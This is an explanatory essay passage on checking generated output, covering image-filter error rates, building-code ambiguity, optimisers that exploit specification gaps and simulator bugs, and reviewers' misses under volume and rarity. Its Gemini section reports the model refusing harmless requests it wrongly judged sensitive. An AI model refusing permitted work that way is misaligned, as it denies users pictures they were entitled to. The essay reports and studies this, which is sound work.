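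The next version comes as two models, Sunburst and Flare. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, 1.09% of test prompts for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare led to an unsafe picture that the filters did not block, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The earlier card reported 0.87% for nominally the same product as Images 2.0, so the rate evidently depends a good deal on the test. According to both cards, the test prompts are much more difficult than normal traffic.

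The percentages in the Images 2.5 card also show that, for Sunburst, the filters blocked about 95% of all unsafe pictures and more than 99% of the sexual ones, but only 78% of those in the category of violent and non-violent wrongdoing. One plausible explanation is that nudity is visible in the picture itself, whereas a diagram of a lock could be meant for a lesson or a burglary. The filters let through no extremist pictures, but the percentages for that category are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts.

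These figures all depend on automated labels. If the grader and the filters miss the same fault, the picture counts as safe. Neither card reports how many acceptable pictures the filters stopped, so readers learn the filters' sensitivity but not their specificity.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports the share of unsafe content that the video generator's filters blocked (sensitivity) and the share of harmless content they let through (specificity). Sensitivity ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. Specificity ranged from 94.6% for self-harm to 99.11% for extremism and hate. Self-harm thus had both the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity.

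### Building codes and ambiguous requirements

OpenAI acknowledges that whether a request or output is acceptable can depend on context. It writes in its Sora 2 card that some misuse can't be evaluated without additional information, and its filters for Images 2.5 analyse an uploaded picture together with the user's prompt, because an edit can be malicious even if the photograph is harmless. How often context matters is hard to measure for pictures. Buildings offer better evidence, because governments put their building requirements in writing and researchers have tried for about fifty years to have software check designs against them.

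*Unpacking Ambiguity in Building Requirements to Support Automated Compliance Checking* (Zhang, Ma and Nisbet, 2023) reports that existing systems can only deal with requirements that include a quantity or a specified property. People still have to check the remaining 53% by hand, mainly because the wording is ambiguous. A program can easily test the width of a corridor, but it can do much less with the commitment of Britain's National Health Service to a "clean, safe, secure and suitable environment", which is quoted in *Automated compliance checking in healthcare building design* (Soliman-Junior, Tzortzopoulos and colleagues, 2021). Drawing on earlier research, that paper explains that such language can have an open-ended number of meanings and that judging compliance takes a good deal of interpretation in context.

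Better drafting would remove only some of the ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues analysed official guidance notes for health buildings and found that some ambiguous clauses were unintentional, caused by loose language or knowledge the writers took for granted, while others were intentional. A regulator who asks for a "suitable" waiting room may want the architect to use judgement, and a programmer who replaces the word with a minimum floor area changes the requirement.

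Software can help find the clauses that a person needs to check. Zhang and Ma (2023), in *Using machine learning for automated detection of ambiguity in building requirements*, trained a classifier to do this with a recall of 99.0%, a precision of 71.1% and an accuracy of 78.2%. If recall and precision refer to ambiguous clauses, the three figures imply that about 53% of the clauses in the test were ambiguous, which matches the share that people have to check by hand. They also imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 45% of the clear clauses. Its precision was still respectable because ambiguous clauses are so common.

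Language models have made it easier to turn written requirements into code. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) says they are widely used for this, but still calls the conversion the main bottleneck. Success rates in this field also need some caution, because most methods rely on a person to pick out the interpretable clauses first, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Text Classification-Based Approach for Evaluating and Enhancing the Machine Interpretability of Building Codes*. A language model could judge whether a waiting room is "suitable", but a person would then have to check whether the regulator agrees.

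Dimyadi and colleagues (2020), who studied New Zealand's building code, cite reports that rules written directly into a checking program are costly to maintain because regulations change so often. Automated checking is still very useful if software can test 47% of the requirements on every design, including designs that no person will open. The share would probably be smaller for posters and pictures, which have no detailed code of requirements.

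### Gemini's pictures of people

A sensible instruction can fail in a context its author did not consider. In February 2024, Google switched off the Gemini app's feature for creating pictures of people, three weeks after introducing it. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning did not allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those set in a particular historical period, so some pictures were inaccurate. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

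Raghavan does not specify whether "tuning" meant a standing instruction, a change in training or both, but this makes little difference to the argument against rules. "Show a range of people" works well for "football players" and badly for "the football team of an English boarding school in 1880". Google had to settle its approach before it saw the request, so it could not know which case applied. In the same month, the same product let faults through and blocked good designs, as the argument predicts. But Raghavan gives no counts, so his account does not show how common either error was.

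In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would return with a new model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users in English. Quartz reported that Google had improved its evaluation sets, held red-teaming exercises (deliberate attempts to provoke faults) and adopted clear product principles. The tool still would not draw identifiable real people in a photographic style, or any minors, according to Silicon UK's *Google Restarts Gemini AI’s Image Generation Of People*. The ban on minors also blocks harmless pictures, such as a family with children at breakfast, which Google evidently considered an acceptable loss.

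In February 2026 the app moved to Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, also called Nano Banana 2 (9to5Google, 2026). In the model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind promises "historically accurate scenes" but lists factuality among the model's remaining weaknesses. The card gives no figures for what the filters catch or how often the model refuses harmless requests, so outsiders can't tell from it how much of either problem remains.

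### False alarms in a million outputs

Even a very accurate rule can raise mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a generator makes one million pictures, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are faulty. A rule with a sensitivity of 95% catches 950 of the faulty pictures and misses 50. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the 999,000 acceptable pictures, or 9,990.

| | Faults | Acceptable pictures | Total |
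|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Rule lets pass | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged items that are real faults, depends heavily on how common faults are. Only 8.7% of the flagged pictures are faults, whereas Zhang and Ma's classifier had a precision of 71%, even with a specificity of perhaps 55%, because more than half of its clauses were ambiguous. A buyer therefore learns very little from a quoted precision unless the vendor also says how common faults were in the test.

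The rule is still useful because it reduces the rate of faulty pictures from one in 1,000 before screening to about one in 20,000 among those that pass. It also blocks 9,990 good pictures, about 1% of the total, and whether that is too many depends on who wanted them.

The Sora 2 rates give similar results if one applies them to a million videos with the same assumed prevalence of 0.1% in each category:

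| Filter | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism and hate | 968 | 32 | 8,891 | 9.8% |
| Violence and gore | 951 | 49 | 29,970 | 3.1% |
| Self-harm | 997 | 3 | 53,946 | 1.8% |

OpenAI collected its prompts from people who were trying to provoke the system, so the harmless items were probably harder to judge than ordinary requests, and the real number of false alarms may be a good deal lower. The number of faults in real use is also unknown and matters just as much. With ten times as many faults, nearly half of the flags in the million-picture example would be correct.

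### Moving the threshold

An operator who wants to miss fewer faults can lower the classifier's threshold so that it flags items with lower scores, but many more of these additional items will be harmless than faulty. Suppose that in the example a lower threshold raises the sensitivity from 95% to 99% and reduces the specificity from 99% to 95%. The rule then catches 990 faults and misses ten, but it raises 49,950 false alarms. The operator has stopped 40 more faults by blocking 39,960 more good pictures, or 999 for each fault. A higher threshold might have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, which would reduce the false alarms to 999 but let 200 faults through.

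Adding another filter has much the same effect as lowering a threshold, because the system stops everything that either filter would stop, including good pictures. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the prompt check caught 60 faults that the image check missed, but it presumably also refused some requests that would have led to acceptable pictures.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The owner of an automatic T-shirt shop loses almost nothing by blocking 5% of the good slogans, because nobody asked for any particular one, and so should set the threshold low. In an image tool, every false alarm means refusing someone a picture they asked for. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's lead for model behaviour, describes the company's 2025 policy for GPT-4o images as a move away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas, towards a more precise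 focus on real-world harm. One product can also have several thresholds. In Sora 2, OpenAI applied stricter ones to users who might be under 18 and to videos in the public feed.

Changing a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error at the expense of the other. To reduce both at once, the operator needs a better classifier or another source of judgement, such as a person who reviews whatever the rule flags. Checking the 10,940 flagged pictures in the example would take about 15 hours at five seconds each, compared with nearly 1,400 hours for the whole million. A careful reviewer could restore most of the 9,990 good pictures, but would never see the 50 faults that the rule let pass.

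## Designs that meet the specification and are still wrong

Unlike an image filter, which checks only the finished image, engineering software applies its tests thousands of times during the design process and uses the results to choose which shapes to keep and which to change. The finished part has therefore passed every test the engineer entered. But it may be wrong in any respect the engineer left out, and the search makes such errors more likely.

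### The loop, followed by hand

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes genetic algorithms and similar programs, which imitate breeding. They score each candidate with a "fitness function", a formula for what the researcher wants, and vary the best ones to make the next generation. Other programs keep only one candidate and change it a little at a time, but they repeat the same steps of proposing a shape, simulating it, scoring it and varying the best.

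Suppose a program is designing a metal bar that sticks out 100 mm from a wall and has to carry a downward load of 900 newtons at its free end, about the weight of a 90-kilogram person. The metal can bear a stress of 200 newtons per square millimetre, and the bar may be at most 30 mm tall. The program looks for the bar that uses the least metal without exceeding the stress limit. For a bar of thickness *b* and height *h*, the highest stress is 6 × force × length ÷ (*b* × *h*²), which here is 540,000 ÷ (*b* × *h*²).

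| Thickness × height (mm) | Cross-section (mm²) | Stress, load straight down | Program's decision | Stress, load tilted 5° sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 20 | 200 | 135 | start | 158 |
| 8 × 20 | 160 | 169 | keep | 205 |
| 6 × 20 | 120 | 225 | reject | 290 |
| 5 × 24 | 120 | 188 | keep | 265 |
| 4 × 26 | 104 | 200 | keep | 312 |
| 3 × 30 | 90 | 200 | keep | 374 |

The last bar is the lightest that meets the specification, with 55% less metal than the first. But nobody entered a tilted load, so the program never calculated the stresses in the right-hand column, which rose with every change it kept. The first bar could bear a load tilted by five degrees. At the same tilt, the stress in the last bar exceeds the limit by 87%. Even with nothing hanging from it, a sideways push of 90 newtons would bring the last bar to the limit. Height matters more than thickness when the load pulls straight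 down, so the program made the bar taller and thinner. This removed metal that resisted sideways forces, because the program's calculations counted only that metal's weight.

Senhora, Menezes and Paulino (2023), in *Topology optimization with local stress constraints and continuously varying load direction*, found the same problem in a much more complex part. Their program designed a two-dimensional bracket by setting the amount of material in each of 220,000 small cells. When they optimised it for a downward load, it stayed within the stress limit only for that direction and its opposite, and small changes of angle raised the stress sharply. A bracket that could bear the load at up to 15 degrees either side needed 23% more material, and one for all directions needed 58% more. The simple bar would need more than twice the metal for the same 15 degrees, because at full height it can only be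 made thicker, while the bracket program could rearrange the whole shape.

Entering a second load does not always solve the problem either, because the program has to combine the results into one score. SolidWorks' *Min Max Formulation for Topology* explains that the package's standard score adds up a part's compliance, or flexibility, under each load. Suppose one part has compliances of 1, 1 and 7 under three loads, and another has 4, 4 and 4. The first part ranks better on the standard score, with a total of 9 against 12, even though it is much more flexible than the second under the third load. The min-max formulation treats each load separately and would rank the second part higher.

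### Searching compared with drawing at random

A random generator can also produce a bar that is weak sideways, but nothing steers it towards one. Suppose a flaw in the simulator gives one shape in 10,000 a perfect score that it does not deserve. Someone who draws 1,000 shapes at random has a 90% chance of getting none of these. A search that scores 100,000 shapes will find about ten, and because it returns whatever scores best, nearly every run will end with a faulty design.

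This calculation assumes that the search tries shapes evenly. Real searches mostly make small changes to designs that already score well, so they may never reach an isolated flaw, or may go straight to one if the scores rise along the way. The result also depends on how many versions of each solution exist. In one of the experiments that Lehman and colleagues collected, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They expected the robots to steer smoothly, but many spun their way there. Smooth steering needs a delicate balance between the wheels, whereas a very large share of possible settings produce spinning. The unexpected solution was a good one in this case, because the spinning robots also coped better with high speeds and with differences between motors.

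### How experimenters noticed

Sometimes a design scored well because of a flaw in the simulator. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier by adjusting the pressure on a cable. He expected this to take many generations, but almost at once the program returned nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary program, so he turned to the physics simulator. Some solutions produced forces too large for the computer to store, and the simulator recorded them as zero. Since a low force meant little strain on the aircraft and pilot, the most violent braking got the best score.

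In other cases somebody had to look at the design itself. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but a few were tall towers that did not move. He excluded the towers by changing the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures then scored almost ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole that toppled over and swung its foot into the air, making a somersault instead of a jump.

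Looking at a design helps catch errors only if the observer knows what a sensible one looks like. Marc Schoenauer's program inferred underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. Its high scores delighted the experimenters until a specialist saw the layers and called them absurd. William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a physics model that his collaborators trusted. The program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

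Reviewers can also be wrong to suspect a design. Babak Hodjat's system solved a logic problem with what seemed to be too few rules, so the experimenters tested the solution on every possible input and found that it was always right. The program had used the order in which the computer evaluated the rules.

Lehman and colleagues say the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. This is an informed opinion, since they chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and such a collection can't show how often searches go wrong. It also includes only cases that somebody noticed. Another example in the collection is a design for an optical system that was twice as good as earlier ones, except that one lens was more than 20 metres thick. Anyone would notice a lens that thick, but a bar 3 mm thick and 30 mm tall looks ordinary.

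### Describing what a table is for

In *Six Generative Design Pitfalls to Avoid*, Bentley (2023) recalls proposing in 1993 to evolve designs for his doctorate. A panel of professors doubted that anyone could specify a useful object well enough for a program to design it. One tapped the table and asked how he could define its function without telling the computer the design. Bentley replied that he could measure whether a table of any shape held objects above the ground, was light enough to move and did not fall over. He wrote each requirement as a separate module that a user could switch on or off.

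The method worked. His program designed a table with four legs, another with a small, heavy base, and a third with a weight hidden inside a flat base. He built some of the tables and still uses one in his living room. His list of requirements was still far from complete, since nothing in it required room for a person's knees. A user would probably notice that omission at once and add a module for it, but would be less likely to think of a child climbing on the edge of the table.

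In a 2024 review of 15 design tools, Peckham and colleagues found none that could identify the problem to be solved or judge whether a definition of it was appropriate. The software can calculate how well a bracket bears the loads on a list, but an engineer has to decide whether the list is right. A newer language model might well suggest adding a sideways load if asked to criticise the list, but someone would still have to ask it and then decide which suggestions to accept.

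Bentley, who writes for the research arm of Autodesk, which sells such software, also warns of biased results. He traces the bias to the training data, the measures of success and the representation, meaning how the program encodes a shape. The artist William Latham's program Mutator let anyone evolve pictures by choosing favourites, but the results were always recognisably Latham's because he had built his own forms into it. Bias of this kind is hard to detect from the outputs. If a program can only represent parts made of straight bars, every part it returns may be sound, and the engineer will not find out that a curved part would have been lighter.

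### Guarantees built into the generator

When engineers can state a requirement exactly, they can make it a constraint instead of hoping that the score covers it. Senhora and colleagues did this for the worst stress over a whole range of load directions, so a bracket that exceeded the limit at any angle in the range would not count as a solution. For two loads that vary independently, they could not calculate the worst case directly, so they used an upper bound. In a sample of 100 million random cases, the bound was 3.7% too high on average and 24.1% at most. This error is on the safe side, but it leads to some unnecessary material. The guarantee assumes that the load always acts at the same place and that the material deforms in proportion to the load, so it does not cover a load that moves along the bracket or metal that has begun to bend permanently.

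Another approach is to write a generator that can produce only designs with the required property, which programmers call "correct by construction". The level generator described earlier checks the rocks only after laying them. A program could instead draw a path from the start to the exit first, then place rocks only on other squares. Every level would then be solvable without a check.

On a grid of 15 by 15 squares, the shortest path between opposite corners covers 29 squares if the player cannot move diagonally. The program may fill the other 196 with rocks, which leaves a solvable level with one corridor and no decisions for the player to make. The guarantee does not cover whether a level is interesting, or whether it is too easy for its place in the game. It also depends on the program's assumptions about what a player can do. If a designer later puts a locked door on the path, or makes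 the character too wide for a single square, the proof no longer applies.

A search also keeps optimizing whatever a constraint leaves open. For example, a search for the solvable level with the most rocks would return the corridor every time.

Bentley describes an attempt at Autodesk to have a model learn a representation concentrated on designs that satisfy the constraints. This makes searching much easier, but a learned representation guarantees valid designs only if everything it can express satisfies the constraints, and someone has to verify that separately.

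### Independent simulation and physical tests

An engineer who needs to be surer of a part can simulate it again with different software, then build and test it. A second simulator would probably have exposed the flaw in Feldt's brakes, since it is unlikely to turn an enormous force into zero at the same point. But it would not help with the 3 mm bar if the engineer gave it the same list of loads, and neither would a physical test that pulled the bar straight down. To catch a load missing from the specification, someone has to draw up the test loads without copying them from it.

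The test also has to stay separate from the search. Charles Ofria studied self-copying programs and wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation. Copying speeds held steady for a while, then began to rise again. He had used the same inputs in every test, and the programs that survived were those that stopped copying when they received those inputs. Varying the inputs helped but did not solve the problem. He eventually had to track copying speed down each line of descent while the programs ran. An engineer who reruns a search until a part passes the final test does something similar on a small scale, because the test then helps select the part.

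Physical tests matter most when nobody can explain why a design works. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes radio chips that Vinay Chenna designed with Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California. Chenna's program divides up to seven layers of metal into tiny pixels and starts from a simple shape such as a spiral. It adds or removes one pixel at random, simulates the circuit, and keeps the change if performance improves. A single component has about 10³²⁴ possible layouts, and the chips look like QR codes. Chenna says that he and Hashemi do not have "any explanation for why these geometries work", and Hashemi, who has designed such circuits for nearly 30 years, says the same.

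The chips do work. The program considers only layouts that existing factories can make, and Tower Semiconductor manufactured the chips by its standard process. The power amplifiers, which drive a device's antenna, reached an efficiency of more than 30%. Princeton University (2025) also reports that layouts from its own researchers often defy intuition and outperform traditional chips. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes a search that used a trained network's predictions instead of a full simulation. The researchers then built three of the resulting devices, which are patterned surfaces that control radio waves. Building them was important because a search can select designs that score well only through the network's errors, just as it can with a simulator's errors.

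A design that nobody understands may still be good, but its measurements hold only for the conditions of the test. In an experiment by Adrian Thompson, a program configured a chip to tell two signals apart, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. Thompson then found that the circuit worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on quirks of that particular chip. It also performed worse when he switched off parts that were not connected to the main circuit. An engineer who understands a layout can often predict when it will fail. An engineer who doesn't has to test several copies at different temperatures and voltages. Gruet's article, a university press piece, gives no results from such tests.

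### Choosing among hundreds of valid designs

Once the invalid designs are gone, the engineer may still have hundreds to choose from. The engineer can first discard every design that another one beats on all the measures. Suppose 300 brackets meet the specification and the engineer compares them by weight and cost. If they are sorted from lightest to heaviest, the tenth remains only if it is the cheapest of the first ten, which has a one in ten chance if weight and cost are unrelated. Adding these chances for all 300 (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on) gives about six remaining designs. With five unrelated measures, about 84 would remain. Even more remain when measures conflict, as when lighter parts bend more.

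The measures alone don't determine which of these designs to choose. The engineer can decide explicitly how much each measure matters, or can look at the designs and choose by something that nobody scored. Bentley did the latter when he evolved a car in a simulated wind tunnel and the program gave it a rear spoiler like two large rabbit ears. He kept the rest of the car unchanged and asked for another spoiler, and the program produced a clean, conventional one. He felt then that he had cheated. After years of work with architects and artists, he now thinks that designers should be able to step in at any stage, partly because their requirements change as they see what is possible.

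An engineer choosing by eye can reject designs with rabbit ears but can't see whether a design is weak against sideways loads. Choosing the best score is no safer, because the top design among 300 is the most likely to rank where it does because of a gap in the specification. The engineer can learn more by simulating the surviving designs again under loads that the search never used. In the bar example, tilting the load by five degrees would have ruled out every bar except the first.

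## What human reviewers miss when there is much to look at

An engineer with only a few brackets left to review can spend an hour on each. People who review slogans or pictures from a generator usually have seconds for each one, and more arrive every day. They can let a fault through because they run out of time before reaching it, because they look at it without noticing it, or because they accept a machine's verdict without forming their own. These causes need different remedies. For example, hiring more reviewers gives a team more time but does not make anyone more attentive.

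### Twenty seconds a design

Suppose a shop employs eight reviewers, who each work seven hours a day and spend 20 seconds on a design. Each can review 1,260 designs a day, for a total of 10,080. Output then triples to 30,240 designs a day. The shop can leave 20,160 designs unreviewed every day, cut the time per design to 6.7 seconds, or increase its staff to 24 reviewers and keep the old pace.

Hiring solves the problem only for a while if output keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper about patent offices, courts and journals, defines the load on reviewers as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs. If the load grows by 30% a year, it doubles in 2.6 years, so even if the team doubles in size, each reviewer's load is back to its original level by then. The time per design can grow too, since a poster with eight elements takes longer to check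 than a five-word slogan.

What reviewers miss when they speed up is harder to determine. Naito cites a study of patent examiners who had fewer hours for each application after they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. But examiners spend hours on each application, so the study doesn't show what a shop's reviewers miss when their review time falls from 20 seconds to seven.

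A hurried reader probably judges more by appearance, and generated work tends to look finished. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that academic reviewers can no longer use a paper's length and polish to judge how much effort went into it. That is an opinion, but *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) gives an example. The researchers had a model write a literature review that seemed competent at first, then found that it left out eleven of the papers they had assigned. Even a slow reader could not have discovered this from the prose alone, because the check requires the list of assigned papers.

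### A company where output tripled

The best measurements of this pressure on reviewers come from software, where a colleague normally reads each proposed code change, or pull request, before it is merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In that time, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

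People at the company reviewed a smaller share of the work, and they read what they did review more lightly. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Automated review expanded from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

These percentages show only part of the change, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. The number with a reviewer's comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people did more substantive reviewing in total, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

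He and colleagues did not find that a wave of bad code followed. The share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature. These results count against the idea that quality collapses once reviewers fall behind. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught most of what people would have caught, or perhaps the human reviews that disappeared had never caught much.

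He and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence has limits. Their measures miss defects that nobody has noticed, failures in service and code that is hard to maintain, and a steady merge rate means little once approval has become lenient or automatic. The result is less reassuring for a poster shop than for a software company. Programmers often learn about faulty code when a program crashes, but an offensive poster prints normally, and the shop may not learn of the problem until a customer complains.

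### When there is seldom anything to find

Reviewers miss faults even when they have plenty of time, and they miss a larger share when faults are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed people cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs and asked whether any of the objects was a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. People hardly ever reported a tool that was not there. They also answered "no" much sooner when only 1% of the displays contained a tool.

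These rates would matter a good deal in the earlier example of a million pictures, where 950 of the flagged pictures, about 9%, were faulty. If reviewers missed 16% of those 950, they would approve about 150 faulty pictures, three times as many as the rule had let through. Reviewers are still best assigned to the flagged pictures, because faults are far rarer in the unfiltered million and reviewers would probably miss a larger share of them there.

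Many later experiments found the same effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, when targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one, meaning they wanted more evidence first, but they did not become worse at telling targets from other objects. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention. If the threshold is the problem, a manager might try to persuade reviewers that faults are more common than they seem, but shorter shifts might do more good if reviewers' minds are wandering.

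Even experienced reviewers can miss more when what they are looking for is rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a report on work by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, specialists missed 30% of cancers when the scans were mixed into their normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

Design faults are also hard to catch because they come in many kinds, and each kind may be far rarer than faults as a whole. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, examines a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A poster reviewer might similarly catch most swear words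 but miss the one brewery logo above a picture of schoolchildren.

Faults are also often hard to describe in advance, so reviewers may have to look for a very broad category, such as anything a customer would find offensive. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched for both specific targets and targets defined only by category. When the category targets were the rarer kind, people missed 37.5% of them and only 5% of the specific ones.

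### From luggage to slogans

These experiments used photographs, letters, luggage and medical scans. Published measurements of the low-prevalence effect among content moderators, or among people who review generated images, are hard to find, so its size in those groups is uncertain. Moderators are susceptible to a different bias. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, professionals rated headlines as more accurate if they had seen them before, whether or not the headlines were true, though a prompt to think about accuracy helped. This bias could also affect people who see near-copies of the same design all day.

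The effect probably applies most to crowded pictures. A reviewer has to find a stray trademark in the corner of a street scene before judging it, much as a baggage screener has to find a knife in a suitcase. A five-word slogan is in full view, so a reviewer who passes a bad one has misread or misjudged it.

Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. Shop reviewers seldom find out about faults they missed, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished.

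Rarity can also make people flag too much. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people sorted items one at a time along a continuous scale, without feedback. As one category became rarer, they widened it to include items they would previously have left out. A reviewer who has seen nothing vulgar all morning might therefore start rejecting slogans that are merely cheeky. The shop would lose some good designs, and its standard would drift without anyone deciding to change it.

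### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation, or to treat the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong, without checking enough to justify it. Its effects are easy to confuse with those of faults being rare. In the million-picture example, a reviewer who approved every picture the rule had passed, without looking at any of them, would be right 99.995% of the time and would have very little reason to stop trusting the rule. If that reviewer approves a faulty picture, an observer can't tell whether they deferred to the rule or had stopped expecting to find faults.

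An experiment can separate the faults people miss because they defer to a machine from those they would miss anyway. Two groups review the same designs, and one group also sees a machine's verdicts, some of which are deliberately wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that people without the verdicts miss 16% of the faults the machine wrongly passed, and people with the verdicts miss 40% of them. The difference of 24 percentage points is due to deference. The two things to look for in a study of automation bias are therefore a comparison group and known errors by the machine.

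Much of the recent evidence about generated text is weaker. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey from AAAI-26, an AI conference that provided machine-written reviews of submitted papers alongside human ones. Only 13.8% of respondents said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, while 55.6% disagreed, and 49.4% thought it had overlooked points that a human reviewer would have caught. These answers suggest that respondents did not defer to the AI in everything. But reviewers who were influenced without noticing would also have said that the AI review changed nothing, and the survey could not compare respondents' judgements with a correct answer.

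The approvals without comment at He and colleagues' company are also ambiguous, because reviewers may have trusted the automated review, lacked time, or found nothing to say. According to Naito's summary of earlier research, trust in AI is a major driver of automation bias, and explanations of the machine's reasoning have often failed to reduce it. If so, a shop can't fix the problem just by printing the filter's reasons beside each picture.

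Deferring to a machine sometimes does little harm, because the person could not have done better alone. In a 2023 experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people with no machine verdict to follow watched five videos after a warning that at least one was a deepfake, a fabricated video of a real person. Exactly one was, and 78.4% of the viewers failed to single it out. Among those who chose one video, 39.3% chose correctly, which is better than the 20% expected from guessing but still unreliable. For a fault of this kind, a reviewer with a mediocre detector may well do best to follow it.

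When reviewers can judge a design themselves, a firm can ask them to record their assessment before they see the machine's. This makes review slower, because they can no longer use the machine's assessment to decide which designs to examine for longer.

### What the remedies cost

The shop with 30,240 designs a day and 56 hours of reviewers' time can organise the work in several ways. The table assumes 20 seconds per reading unless it gives another figure.

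| Arrangement | Hours of review a day | Designs nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
| Read every design once | 168 | 0 |
| The same, with one planted fault for every five designs | about 202 | 0 |
| Read every design twice | 336 | 0 |
| Graded review: 60 seconds for 5% of designs, 10 seconds for 25%, none for the rest | about 46 | 21,168 |
| Make only 10,080 designs | 56 | 0 |

#### Planted faults

Airports already plant faults using a system called Threat Image Projection, in which a computer inserts a false gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and screeners who score badly have to take further training. A shop that only wants to measure its reviewers can do this in little time, since 100 planted faults a day take 33 minutes to read. If the team catches 84 of them, its true detection rate for faults of that kind probably lies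 between 75% and 90%. To learn how common real faults are, the shop needs a random sample of its designs.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting targets also makes people better at finding real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a planted T, each followed by feedback, raised the share of the other Ts that students found. In a version with two kinds of target and an eye tracker, the share rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

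The benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. When 160 people searched for both Ts and Os, those who had only one of the letters planted got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's gaze towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more items before giving up, which may explain this. Planting swear words will therefore do little to help a reviewer notice the brewery and the schoolchildren, and the shop can only plant kinds of fault that somebody has thought of.

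The evidence on false alarms conflicts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of common targets with feedback helped in an earlier study by Wolfe's group but also raised false alarms, whereas Becker and colleagues saw no increase. Planting also creates a practical problem that the laboratory studies did not have. Someone has to make the faulty designs and remove every one afterwards, or the shop may sell one.

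#### Slower searches and forced choices

Researchers have tried several ways to make people search more carefully, with little success. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which researchers showed people the parts of a display they had not yet looked at, made them wait before answering, or split each display in half. None of these methods removed the effect.

Changing the question did help. In an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, which Becker and colleagues also describe, people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of deciding whether a target was present. Becker and colleagues point out that this would be hopeless at an airport, where nearly every choice would be a false alarm. A slogan shop could use this method because it loses little by discarding good slogans. If reviewers discarded the worst slogan on every page of 20, the shop would lose 5% of its designs.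 If 1% of slogans were faulty, fewer than 2% of pages would contain more than one faulty slogan. This is an extrapolation from a laboratory task, and a reviewer would still have to recognise the faulty slogan as the worst.

#### Double reading

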